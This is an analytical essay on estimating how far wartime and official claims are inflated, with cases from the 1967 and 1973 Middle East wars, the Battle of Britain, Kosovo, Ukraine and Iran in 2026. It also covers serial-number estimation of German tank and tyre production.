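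Two days later, the Israeli government sent Washington an estimate by Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, according to *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005). Mossad claimed that the Arab armies, with Soviet backing, badly outgunned Israel. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, asked his Office of National Estimates for an appraisal and received it within five hours. The office did not believe that the document was "a serious estimate of the sort they would submit to their own high officials". It thought the estimate was probably a gambit to get the United States to provide military supplies, make more public commitments to Israel, approve Israeli military initiatives and put more pressure on the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

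This reasoning is close to George's indirect method. The office asked what the Israelis wanted from the document's reader, and found that an alarming estimate made sense as a request for help. But an honest estimate from a frightened government would make sense for the same reason, so the motive couldn't show whether this one was honest. The office could settle the question because the CIA had its own figures for both sides' forces and the Israelis could not show that the Arabs would win.

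In *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States*, a memorandum dated 26 May 1967, the CIA acknowledged that the Arab states had more aircraft, tanks, guns, ships and men. But it judged Israel superior in training, maintenance, morale and command, and said that friction among Arab leaders hampered their side. The agency forecast that Israel could almost certainly control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if Israel attacked first, or within two or three days if Egypt did. It also forecast that Israeli tanks could break through the Egyptian defences in Sinai within "several days", but would then have to regroup before driving for the Suez Canal.

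The Israelis were therefore right that their enemies outnumbered them, but they exaggerated the consequences. Israel and the United States also disagreed about some numbers. History News Network reports that Israel estimated 100,000 Egyptian troops in Sinai and the United States 50,000. If the American figure was right, the Israeli inflation factor was 2. But the CIA memorandum gives "over 50,000", and *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967) reports that Amit, the head of Mossad, gave a figure of 82,000 about a week later. Egypt may have sent more troops in the meantime, so we can't use the later figure to measure the error in Israel's earlier estimate, and even an exact count would not have shown who would win.

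Israeli officials were more optimistic in other conversations. Mainprize (2023) reports in *A seat at the president's table* that the foreign minister, Abba Eban, admitted at the Pentagon that Israel believed its forces would win, but still pressed for more support. On 1 June Amit told Helms that he expected Israel to win in three to four weeks, with about 4,000 Israeli military losses. Helms passed this on to Johnson the next day in a memorandum (CIA, 1967) that the agency kept secret for decades.

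Amit had a reason to sound confident, so we can't assume he was telling the truth just because he was speaking privately. He thought Israel would decide to strike, and he wanted Washington to give diplomatic support, supply the weapons it had already agreed to, and keep the Soviet Union out. The alarm in the earlier message had also suited its purpose. The difference between the two messages shows that at least one was shaped for its audience, but not which one.

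Israel attacked on 5 June 1967, reached the Suez Canal within four days and won the war in six. Brookings' *The CIA's overlooked intelligence victory in the 1967 war* describes how the CIA quickly told the White House that Israel had fired the first shots, contrary to the Israeli account.

The CIA had correctly forecast who would win, but its forecasts were less exact than some later accounts suggest. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helped write the memorandum of 26 May, has said that it accurately calculated the outcome "down to the day it would end", but the summary gives no such date. In *Middle East Collection Capabilities*, a briefing he prepared after the war, Helms explains that early drafts allowed two to three days to break the Sinai defences and seven to nine to reach the canal if the Israelis had to regroup. He says the analysts had to be less specific to get other agencies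 to agree. The Israelis advanced faster than even the drafts predicted. Also on 26 May, the CIA's *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (1967) warned that Israel would suffer heavy losses merely driving the Egyptians from the entrance to the gulf.

The analysts also had an easier task than the story suggests. As Mainprize points out, more than a year earlier an American official had called an Israeli defeat extremely unlikely, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Israel would win. The CIA therefore had strong grounds to doubt the Israeli document even without finding anything odd in it. Mainprize also argues that historians have exaggerated the forecast's influence on Johnson, who had other reasons to stay out of the war, including his fear of a clash with the Soviet Union.

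The same agency failed badly six years later. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and American analysts were still saying the evening before that they would not. Nakhleh gives several reasons in a history of the CIA's analytical directorate. The analysts had taken the Egyptian and Syrian presidents' statements about Israel's military superiority as firm proof that the two countries didn't intend to attack. They had also trusted Israeli intelligence, which saw the Egyptian preparations as normal manoeuvres.

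The presidents' statements about Israeli strength may well have been sincere. The analysts' error was to infer that leaders who expected to lose would not fight. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could risk losing a war if he thought it would achieve certain political objectives. In George's terms, the analysts had correctly read what a leader believed but assumed the wrong aim. They had also failed to ask whether he was trying to lull them. In 1967, the CIA had doubted the Israelis when they had an obvious motive to exaggerate. In 1973, the Israelis had no such motive and were honestly mistaken, so looking for one would not have revealed the error.

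### When a subject disappears

Sometimes the best evidence of secret work is that people have stopped talking about the subject. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by anything. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, visited a university library in Voronezh, near the front, two years later to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of nuclei, and the leading researchers had gone quiet. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet physicists do the same.

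Flyorov was right about the Americans, but the silence had other possible explanations:

- Physicists might have moved to other war work, such as radar.
- The journals might have arrived late or not at all.
- Researchers might have lost interest because fission looked like a dead end.
- Physicists might have withheld papers as a precaution, before anyone was building a bomb.

The silence began in 1940, when American physicists started voluntarily withholding papers on fission because they feared that Germany might use them. The United States did not commit to a full bomb project until later. The missing papers therefore showed that Americans thought the subject worth hiding, but not that they were close to a weapon.

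Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret bomb project. He thinks there is a 90% chance that fission papers would disappear if there were a project, and a 30% chance if there were none, since war disrupts science in many ways. If the papers do disappear, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, so the odds of a project rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%.

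He can improve his estimate by checking other explanations for the silence. If the same journals still arrive and still carry papers on other parts of nuclear physics, disrupted post doesn't explain the gap, and it is less likely that everyone in the field has moved to radar work. If the missing authors haven't begun to publish on something else, they probably didn't just lose interest in the topic. Suppose these checks reduce the probability of an innocent silence from 30% to 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the probability of a secret project rises to about 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the names of the missing physicists mattered as well as the missing topic.

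Silence is most informative when it follows regular publication. So many fission papers appeared in 1939 and 1940 that Flyorov could notice when they stopped. If a country has never published anything about a technology, its continued silence reveals very little. A careful censor can also prevent the inference by letting harmless papers through, so that the subject never disappears from print.

Flyorov's letter did not by itself start the Soviet bomb project, which Stalin's government approved in September 1942. Soviet spies had been reporting on British atomic research since autumn 1941, and they had direct evidence of what Flyorov had inferred using only a library.

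### Press accounts and press releases

Analysts who have no broadcasts or documents to study often rely on newspapers. A newspaper account has usually passed through several people, any of whom may have exaggerated it. This exaggeration is hard to study in military claims because researchers seldom have the original facts. It is easier to study in health news, where anyone can compare a story with the scientific paper behind it.

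Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared press releases and news stories about health and biomedical research with the scientific papers they covered. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, published in 2014 in the BMJ, a medical journal, covers 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and 668 news stories on the same research. The researchers looked for three kinds of statement that were stronger in a release or story than in the paper: advice to readers to change their behaviour, claims that one thing caused another when the paper had found only a correlation, and claims about humans based on research in animals.

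| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In this sample, the exaggeration in science news had often appeared already in the university's press release. If exaggerated and accurate releases get equal coverage, the table implies that when a news story contains an exaggerated causal claim, there is about a 69% probability that the release contained it too. For claims about humans based on animal research, the figure is about 83%. The assumption of equal coverage is reasonable here because the researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more news.

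The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easy to overstate. If a study links coffee to heart disease, for instance, a press officer and a journalist could independently write that coffee causes it. Scientists may also have exaggerated in interviews with both. A causal effect is plausible because the releases came before the stories and journalists often work from them, but measuring it would require an experiment that randomly varied the wording of releases.

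The comparison also takes the scientific paper as the standard. If the paper's claims were exaggerated and the release and the news repeated them faithfully, the study would record no exaggeration. Similarly, comparing a news story with a manufacturer's press release about a missile can show an analyst what the journalist added, but not whether the manufacturer's figures were honest.

An analyst shouldn't apply these percentages to weapons, because they come from a different kind of claim, but can still use the same procedure of finding the earliest version of a claim and comparing each later version with it. For example, if a ministry announces that a missile is "designed to" hit a target 2,000 kilometres away and a newspaper reports that it "can", the newspaper has presented a design goal as an existing capability.

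## Wartime claims checked against records

After a war, historians can often compare one side's claims with the other side's loss records. An air force has to know how many aircraft it lost, and its clerks have little reason to lie to the officers who order replacements. Where such records survive, we can calculate an inflation factor instead of only putting limits on it.

### Double counting in the air

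On 15 September 1940, at the height of the Battle of Britain, the British government announced that its forces had destroyed 185 German aircraft. German records show that about 60 were lost, so the announced figure was about 3.1 times the recorded losses.

Most of the excess probably came from honest mistakes. Several fighters often attacked the same bomber in turn. Each pilot fired for a few seconds, turned away, and looked back to see the bomber falling. German fighters also escaped by diving at full throttle, which made their engines give off dark smoke, and a British pilot could easily think he had shot one down. The intelligence officers who questioned pilots after they landed could merge duplicate reports from one squadron fairly easily, but they had more trouble noticing when pilots from different airfields had claimed the same bomber.

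Double counting gets worse as more aircraft join a fight. Suppose ten bombers are shot down, and 70% of the pilots who attacked each one claim it. If two pilots attacked each bomber, there are 14 claims and the inflation factor is 1.4. If five did, there are 35 claims and the factor is 3.5, even though the pilots are just as honest and careful.

The British figures fit this explanation. Over the whole battle, from July to October, British forces claimed 2,698 German aircraft and the Germans lost 1,733, so claims were only 1.6 times actual losses. The fighting on 15 September was among the largest of the battle.

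### The American fleet that Japan didn't sink

In October 1944, American aircraft carriers attacked Japanese airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan. Japanese aircraft attacked the fleet for several days, often at dusk or at night, and Japan's Imperial General Headquarters announced that they had sunk 11 carriers and two battleships. In fact, they had badly damaged two cruisers and sunk nothing. The inflation factor for ships sunk is undefined because the actual number was zero.

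Many of the Japanese airmen were poorly trained, and in the dark some mistook burning aircraft, including their own, for burning ships. Headquarters then added up their reports. Eizo Hori, an army intelligence officer, asked returning crews how they knew what they had sunk, and warned his superiors not to trust the reported results.

The Japanese army had planned to fight its main battle for the Philippines on the island of Luzon. Because it believed that the American carriers were gone, it decided to fight on Leyte instead, over the objections of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the troops in the Philippines. The original reports were largely honest mistakes, but when Japanese naval search planes soon found American carriers still afloat, the navy deliberately kept this from the army. Japan sent tens of thousands of reinforcements to Leyte, and most of the Japanese soldiers who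 fought there died.

### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999. When the bombing stopped, American officials estimated how much equipment it had destroyed. NATO troops then entered Kosovo, so investigators could visit the places where pilots had reported hits. NATO published a revised estimate in September. In May 2000, Newsweek reported much lower figures, which it said came from an unreleased Air Force report.

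| Equipment | American estimate, June 1999 | NATO estimate, September 1999 | Wrecks found, according to Newsweek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | about 450 | 389 | 20 |

The June estimate overstated tank losses by a factor of 1.3 if the September figure is right, and by a factor of 8.6 if the 14 wrecks were the only tanks lost.

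NATO argued that a count of wrecks was too low because the Yugoslav army had time to remove damaged vehicles before NATO troops arrived. NATO investigators therefore also used cockpit video, satellite images and witnesses. Critics replied that pilots had hit many decoys, and that an army could hardly have removed dozens of wrecked tanks without anyone noticing. Both arguments are reasonable. The wrecks show that at least 14 tanks were destroyed, but the September figure is not an upper limit, because it is NATO's own estimate of its success.

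### Photographs and names from Ukraine

Neither side in the war in Ukraine has opened its records, so analysts have had to estimate minimum losses from public evidence. Oryx, a group of volunteers, collects photographs and videos of destroyed, damaged, abandoned and captured vehicles. It compares the damage and the surroundings to avoid listing a vehicle twice. By the end of 2024 it had listed about 3,700 Russian tanks, while Ukraine's General Staff was claiming about 9,700. If Oryx's list has no duplicates, Ukraine's claim was at most about 2.6 times the true number. The ratio could be much lower, because some wrecks are never photographed, especially behind Russian lines.

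Journalists at Mediazona, an independent Russian news site, and the BBC's Russian service use obituaries, social media posts and graves to list Russian soldiers who have died. By late February 2025 they had more than 95,000 names. The count is a minimum, since some families post nothing.

Russian inheritance records help to estimate how many dead soldiers are missing from the list of names. A notary usually opens a file when somebody dies and leaves property. Suppose that in one age group, notaries opened three files for men for every file for a woman before the war. If they open 1,000 files for women and 5,000 for men in a year of war, there are about 2,000 more files for men than the 3,000 we would expect without the war. If only half of the soldiers on the list have files, the extra files probably represent about 4,000 deaths. The estimate will be too low if families who post obituaries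 are also more likely to claim an inheritance, because fewer than half of all dead soldiers would then have files. It can also miss recent deaths and soldiers who are still officially missing.

Mediazona and Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, used a method of this kind to estimate that about 165,000 Russian soldiers had died by the end of 2024. That December, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said 198,000 had been killed, which is about twice the number of names and 1.2 times the inheritance estimate. Ukraine's General Staff was also claiming about 790,000 Russian "losses", which included the wounded. Comparing that total with the list of dead would give an inflation factor of about 8, mostly because the list excludes the wounded.

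Russia has understated its own losses. In September 2022 its defence minister said that 5,937 soldiers had died. Journalists had already confirmed more deaths than that by name, so their count disproved his claim even though it was only a minimum.

### Claims that Iran's missiles were gone

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and one of their stated aims was to destroy its missiles. On 9 March, President Donald Trump said Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter", according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. The Daily Beast reports that on 8 April, the first day of a ceasefire, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the missile programme "functionally destroyed". The White House said the same day that Iran's arsenal and production capacity had been "razed", according to the Congressional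 Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

These statements are hard to check because they include no missile count. The White House said the campaign had struck more than 450 "ballistic missile targets", but a target might be a launcher, a factory or a tunnel entrance. Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026) reports that Hegseth also said Iran could still shoot and had a little left "buried in bunkers".

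Officials who had seen US intelligence gave reporters much higher estimates of what remained. Some of them told Reuters in late March that a third of the arsenal was confirmed destroyed, the figure mentioned earlier (*US can only confirm about a third of Iran’s missile arsenal destroyed*, Dawn, 2026). Bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. In early May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a confidential CIA analysis had found that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and about 70% of its missiles. Trump had publicly said that only 18 or 19% of the missiles were left (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months*, 2026).

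Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, told senators on 14 May that the published numbers were "not accurate", as Medill reports, but he did not offer his own. The clearest assessment on the record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Its director told Congress in April that Iran "retains thousands of missiles and one-way attack UAVs" (Adams, *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*). That figure combines missiles and drones without giving a number for each, but it is still hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim that the stockpiles were "depleted and decimated".

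Trump's claim that 18 or 19% of the missiles were left implies that about 81% were gone. The CIA's figure implies that 30% were gone, so Trump's claim inflated the losses by a factor of about 2.7. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) suggests that Iran lost between a third and a half, which would make the factor between 1.6 and 2.4. FDD is a research institute that argues for further strikes on Iran, so it is also an interested party. None of these factors is as reliable as the one for 15 September 1940, because nobody has Iran's records.

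The Pentagon preferred to cite how rarely Iran was firing. In March, Hegseth said ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90%, according to the CNN report *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues. This is decent evidence that the strikes had hampered Iran, but a country may also fire less because its launchers are trapped underground or because it is saving missiles. FDD says Iran was conserving its missiles towards the end of the fighting.

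### Destroyed, buried, repaired and newly built

Two honest officials can give very different figures for the same arsenal if they count buried missiles differently. Suppose a country starts a war with 1,000 missiles and then has six months to recover during a ceasefire.

| Condition | At the ceasefire | Six months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready to use | 200 | 500 |
| Buried but intact | 250 | 50 |
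| Damaged | 50 | 10 |
| Destroyed | 200 | 200 |
| Fired | 300 | 300 |

At the ceasefire, one official can truthfully say that 80% of the missiles are gone or out of action, and another can truthfully say that half still exist. Six months later, the country has dug out 200 missiles, repaired 40 and built 60. It now has two and a half times as many usable missiles as at the ceasefire, mostly by recovering and repairing old ones.

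In early April, US intelligence found that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said that only 20 to 25% were operational. According to Britzky and colleagues, Israel left out launchers that were buried or trapped in tunnels, while the US figure may have included them. If the two countries agreed about everything else, about 25 to 30% of the launchers were buried or trapped but not destroyed.

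The launchers were trapped partly because of an American decision. According to Oman Observer, the United States had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so it often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. By early May, military intelligence agencies had reported that Iran had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile facilities. Strobel and colleagues say Iran had also repaired some missiles and finished others that were partly built when the war began.

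Digging out bunkers doesn't explain all the changes in the estimates, though. If the US figure of half in April already included trapped launchers, releasing them could not have raised it to 75% in May. That rise would have required Iran to repair or build many launchers in a month, or US analysts to revise their estimate of the earlier losses. The analysts may well have done so, because ynetnews (2026) reported in April that US officials were struggling to work out how many launchers had originally been in the bunkers.

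The US estimates of Iran's missile losses are also hard to reconcile. In March, US intelligence was supposedly certain that strikes had destroyed a third of Iran's missiles, which would have left about 67% even before subtracting those Iran had fired. In May it found that Iran still had 70%. Either Iran had replaced many of its losses, the March figure was too high, or the two percentages referred to different stocks. According to Oman Observer, the May figure included cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones.

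### The estimates of November 2026

Fighting resumed in July, after another truce. In November, an unnamed Western official told Bloomberg that Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles left and was building about 50 a month, half its pre-war rate. The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month* also cites Bloomberg's own estimate that Iran had fired at least 2,200 since the war began. Days later, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

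We can check such figures against each other, because the missiles Iran has left must equal its pre-war stock, minus those fired and destroyed, plus those built. The usual estimate of the pre-war stock, from Israel, is 2,500. If Iran had kept building 100 a month for all eight and a half months, it would have added 850, for a total of 3,350. But the 1,700 left and the 2,200 fired add up to 3,900, so the figures can't all be right, even if the strikes destroyed none. If the other figures are right, Iran started with at least 3,050 missiles, and more if the strikes destroyed any or production slowed.

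The figures for May conflict even more sharply. Cooper testified that the United States and its partners had intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*. If Iran had started with 2,500 and kept 70%, it would have lost only 750. To lose 1,500 and still have 70%, it would have needed to start with 5,000, or about 4,200 if it had kept building missiles at the pre-war rate. Interception counts may be too high, because two air defence crews can claim the same missile, just as two pilots can claim the same bomber.

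Much of the gap probably exists because 2,500 was never the size of the whole arsenal. FDD points out that Israeli estimates tend to count only missiles that can reach Israel. Iran also has a larger stock of short-range missiles, which it can fire at US bases and Arab countries across the Gulf. Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War*, an opinion piece, argues instead that US intelligence missed more than 1,000 missiles before the war. The United States hasn't published its own pre-war estimate, so outsiders can't convert the CIA's 70% into a number of missiles.

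This also makes it hard to say how far Iran has recovered. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said even 1,500 missiles would mean Iran had restored more than half its pre-war stock, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). That is correct if the stock was 2,500 and both figures cover the same types of missile. If Iran started with 4,200, then 1,500 is only about 36%. "Restored" may also be misleading, because some of these missiles probably survived the strikes and only had to be dug out.

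The November figures are claims by people whose names and motives we don't know. An official might prefer a high estimate either to support resuming the strikes, because it makes Iran look dangerous, or to oppose them, because it suggests that bombing doesn't work. The US agencies reportedly have low confidence in their range. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

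Other news outlets took the range from the Wall Street Journal, and World Israel News put only the upper figure, 2,500, in its headline. Israeli military officials separately estimated that Iran had more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. This supports the range better than the repeated news reports do, although Israel and the United States share intelligence and may have used the same satellite images.

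### When a past factor applies to a new claim

An analyst can reasonably apply an inflation factor from one claim to another if the same kind of people are counting the same kind of thing in similar conditions. Conditions can differ too much even within a single campaign, such as the Battle of Britain. Dividing the 2,698 claims for the whole battle by 3.1, the inflation factor for 15 September, gives about 870 German aircraft, half the true loss. A factor from other days with equally large air battles would be a better guide to 15 September than the average for the whole summer.

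The analyst also needs to know how the earlier exaggeration factor was measured. The factor of 8.6 for tanks in Kosovo divides the number claimed by a minimum count of wrecks, so it is too high if inspectors missed any. Applying it to a later air campaign would assume that the pilots there exaggerate as much as NATO's critics believe its pilots did in 1999. It is safer to use the whole range from 1.3 to 8.6, which means giving the new claim less weight in the discounting calculation described earlier.

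No correction factor could have fixed the Japanese claims of 1944. Dividing the 11 carriers claimed sunk by 3.1 still leaves between three and four, and the true number was zero. When crews attack at night and nobody can inspect the results, the analyst should separately estimate the probability that they hit nothing. Factors derived from claims about enemy losses are also useless for correcting a government's statements about its own losses, which tend to be understated.

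For Iran, the factor of 2.7 depends on a leaked percentage of an unpublished total. If Hegseth or his successor announces that new strikes have destroyed 80% of the missiles, dividing by 2.7 would give about 30%, but that figure would mean little unless the analyst knew whether the 80% included missiles behind blocked tunnel entrances. An analyst would learn more by asking which missiles the Pentagon had counted and watching the entrances for bulldozers.

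## Serial numbers, wreckage and captured weapons

Factories stamp serial numbers on weapons to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. An enemy who captures a few weapons can use those numbers to estimate how many the factory has made, and check the government's claims against that estimate. Statisticians call this the *German tank problem*, after Allied estimates of German tank production in the Second World War.

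### Estimating a total from the highest number

Suppose a country numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to an unknown total. Its enemy captures five at random, numbered 37, 112, 168, 205 and 250. The country must have built at least 250 tanks, and it probably built more, because the enemy is unlikely to have captured the last one.

The gaps between the numbers suggest how much higher. There are 36 uncaptured tanks below number 37, then 74 between 37 and 112, and then 55, 36 and 44 in the remaining gaps. The average gap is 49. If the captures are random, the gap above the highest number should on average be as large as the others, so the estimate is 250 + 49 = 299. In general, if the enemy captures k tanks and the highest number is m, the average gap is m/k − 1, and the estimate is:

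N ≈ m + m/k − 1

*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) credits this formula to the statistician Leo Goodman. Its estimates are correct on average, and they vary less from sample to sample than those of any other formula that is correct on average.

Five captured tanks still leave a wide range of possible totals. If the country had built 455 tanks, each captured tank would have about a 55% chance of being number 250 or lower, and all five would be that low only about 5% of the time. So 455 is an approximate 95% upper limit. If the enemy had captured 20 tanks and the highest number had been 285, the estimate would be almost the same, at 298, but the upper limit would fall to about 331.

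Suppose the government claims to have built 1,000 tanks. If that is true, the probability that five random captures are all numbered 250 or lower is about 0.001. If it has built only 300, the probability is about 0.40. The likelihood ratio therefore favours 300 tanks over 1,000 by about 420 to 1. An analyst who initially thought 1,000 was ten times as likely as 300 should now think 300 is about 42 times as likely as 1,000.

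The other four numbers don't affect the estimate. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) gives the exact probability that the highest number is m. It is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 tanks from those below m, divided by the number of ways to choose k tanks from all N. This probability depends only on m, k and N. The lower numbers still help check whether the captures were random. If they had been 246, 247, 248 and 249, the tanks would probably have come from one recent delivery, and the formula would not apply.

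The analyst may not know that the numbering starts at 1. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, extend the method to this case by using the spread between the lowest and highest numbers. The gap at each end is now unknown, so the analyst adds two average gaps instead of one. In the example, the spread is 213 and the estimate rises to about 319.

All these figures are for tanks built. To estimate how many the country still has, the analyst must subtract its losses.

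### German tyres and tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains that the division needed a new method because spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure for any factory. Analysts therefore chose whichever figure seemed reasonable to them.

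The division started with tyres. British colleagues had recorded the markings on about 2,000, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the month and year of manufacture. The letters were a commercial code that let dealers, but not customers, know a tyre's age. The analysts expected the month letter to have twelve variants, and took the letter that did to be the month. Sorting a maker's tyres by serial number put the month letters in order. Fulda had used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for January to December, and Dunlop had used "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards.

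Once the analysts had worked out the dates, they could see how far each maker's serial numbers advanced in a month. They estimated that Germany was making 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. German records later showed a monthly average of 186,100 for that year. Allied agencies using other methods had estimated between 900,000 and 1,200,000.

Tank production was harder to estimate. The analysts collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, many of them from captured log books, repair records and spare-parts manuals. Each type of tank had its own series, and a central authority had given each manufacturer one or more bands of numbers within it. Manufacturers didn't always use every number in their bands. They also started a new block of 100 whenever they changed the model, which left unused numbers at the end of the old block.

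The analysts used the last two digits of the captured serial numbers to detect unused numbers. If manufacturers had filled every block, about 25% of the captured numbers should have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the first quarter and 10% in the last. If manufacturers always filled the first quarter, the average block contained about 60 tanks (25 ÷ 0.42). Counting every block as 100 tanks would then have overstated production by about two-thirds.

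From 1940, security rules required manufacturers to replace their names on the tanks with three-letter codes. Krupp's factory at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code "bqo" on them, so the analysts could still identify it. They could identify other manufacturers too, because these changed their plates but kept their old number bands, and army inspectors kept using the same personal stamps.

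After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates of monthly tank production with the records of the German armaments ministry. The conventional estimates in their table give the combined view of American and British intelligence in August 1942.

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
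| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8.2 times the true figures. Ruggles and Brodie partly blame German propaganda, which had used the quick victories in Poland and France to create a myth of invincibility. The serial-number estimates were much closer, but the one for June 1940 was still 39% too high.

Popular accounts often make the method look more exact than it was. Mental Floss' *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them* gives an estimate of 255 tanks a month against actual production of 256, while Statistical Consultants Ltd gives 246 against 245. Neither pair of figures appears in Ruggles and Brodie's article. The analysts also had to estimate production separately for each block of numbers, instead of just putting the highest number into a formula, according to *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*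 (2022).

The analysts used a method very like the formula for the Panther, a new German tank. Shortly before the Normandy landings in June 1944, Allied commanders heard rumours that Germany was making it in large numbers. The British had two captured Panthers to examine. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre carried the number of the mould used to make it. On the newer tank, the highest mould number from one tyre maker was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that the maker had about 80 moulds. They made similar estimates for the tank's other two tyre suppliers.

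British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for spare tyres, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panther tanks a month in February 1944. The actual figure was 276. The estimate's accuracy was partly luck, since it assumed that German tyre makers were working at full capacity, but a second method, based on the ratio of moulds to tanks for older types, gave a similar result.

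### When serial numbers mislead

The worst errors in Ruggles and Brodie's account came from incomplete samples. The analysts underestimated Germany's production of assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943. The field teams collecting markings were more interested in tanks and recorded no numbers for many types of assault gun. Markings on the guns themselves pointed to much higher production, but the analysts didn't adopt those figures.

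The analysts could correct a biased sample when they knew what had caused the bias. Aircraft tyres made up only about 15% of production but nearly 60% of the first tyres sampled, because so many German aircraft had crashed in England. The analysts therefore treated aircraft and truck tyres separately.

This method fails if the enemy can't capture the missing weapons. Suppose the government in the earlier example has built 1,000 tanks but keeps the newest 700 in depots at home. The enemy captures only tanks numbered 300 or lower, and an analyst who assumes random captures will confidently reject a true claim. The probability of 0.001 depends on assuming both 1,000 tanks and random capture, and either assumption could be wrong, so the analyst should check where the army keeps its new tanks before concluding that the government lied. Old captures cause a similar problem, since tanks captured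 in January can't include any built in June.

Analysts also have to sort serial numbers by factory before estimating a total, as the embassy did with tyre makers. If two factories each number their tanks from 1 to 300, pooling the serial numbers of captured tanks from both may give an estimate of about 300 when there are 600.

An accurate estimate of components can still overstate the number of finished weapons. The V-1 flying bomb had a complicated final numbering system, so the analysts counted components instead. They estimated that Germany made 18,000 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but it probably made no more than 6,000. The factories had produced the components, but there was too little sheet metal to assemble that many bombs. The analysts knew that their figure didn't fit Germany's rate of V-1 launches, but couldn't explain the difference during the war.

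The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that there were at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when the true number was 1,900. Germany had numbered its experimental rockets in a separate series and used them up in tests, so none of them reached England or Belgium. Over the next four periods, the largest error was 17% and two estimates were exactly right, even though the fullest study used only 25 rockets.

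A government could also falsify serial numbers to support a boast. It could give 300 tanks random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and anyone who captured a few would estimate that there were about 1,000. But the tanks also have engines, gearboxes and wheels, often made by other companies with their own numbering systems. The embassy analysts found that German gearboxes had simple, unbroken series, so they could learn as much from one or two new tanks as from a large sample of chassis numbers. A government that wanted to fool them would have had to falsify the gearbox numbers as well.

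### The weight of the V-2

Serial numbers don't show how powerful a weapon is. In 1943 the British knew that Germany was developing a long-range rocket, but they didn't know how much explosive it could carry. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, describes the dispute that followed.

In May 1943 Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, reported that the rocket might weigh 70 tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. He had combined prisoners' statements with scientific calculations, and warned that the evidence was conflicting. Officials calculated that one such rocket falling on London every hour for a month might in theory kill 108,000 people.

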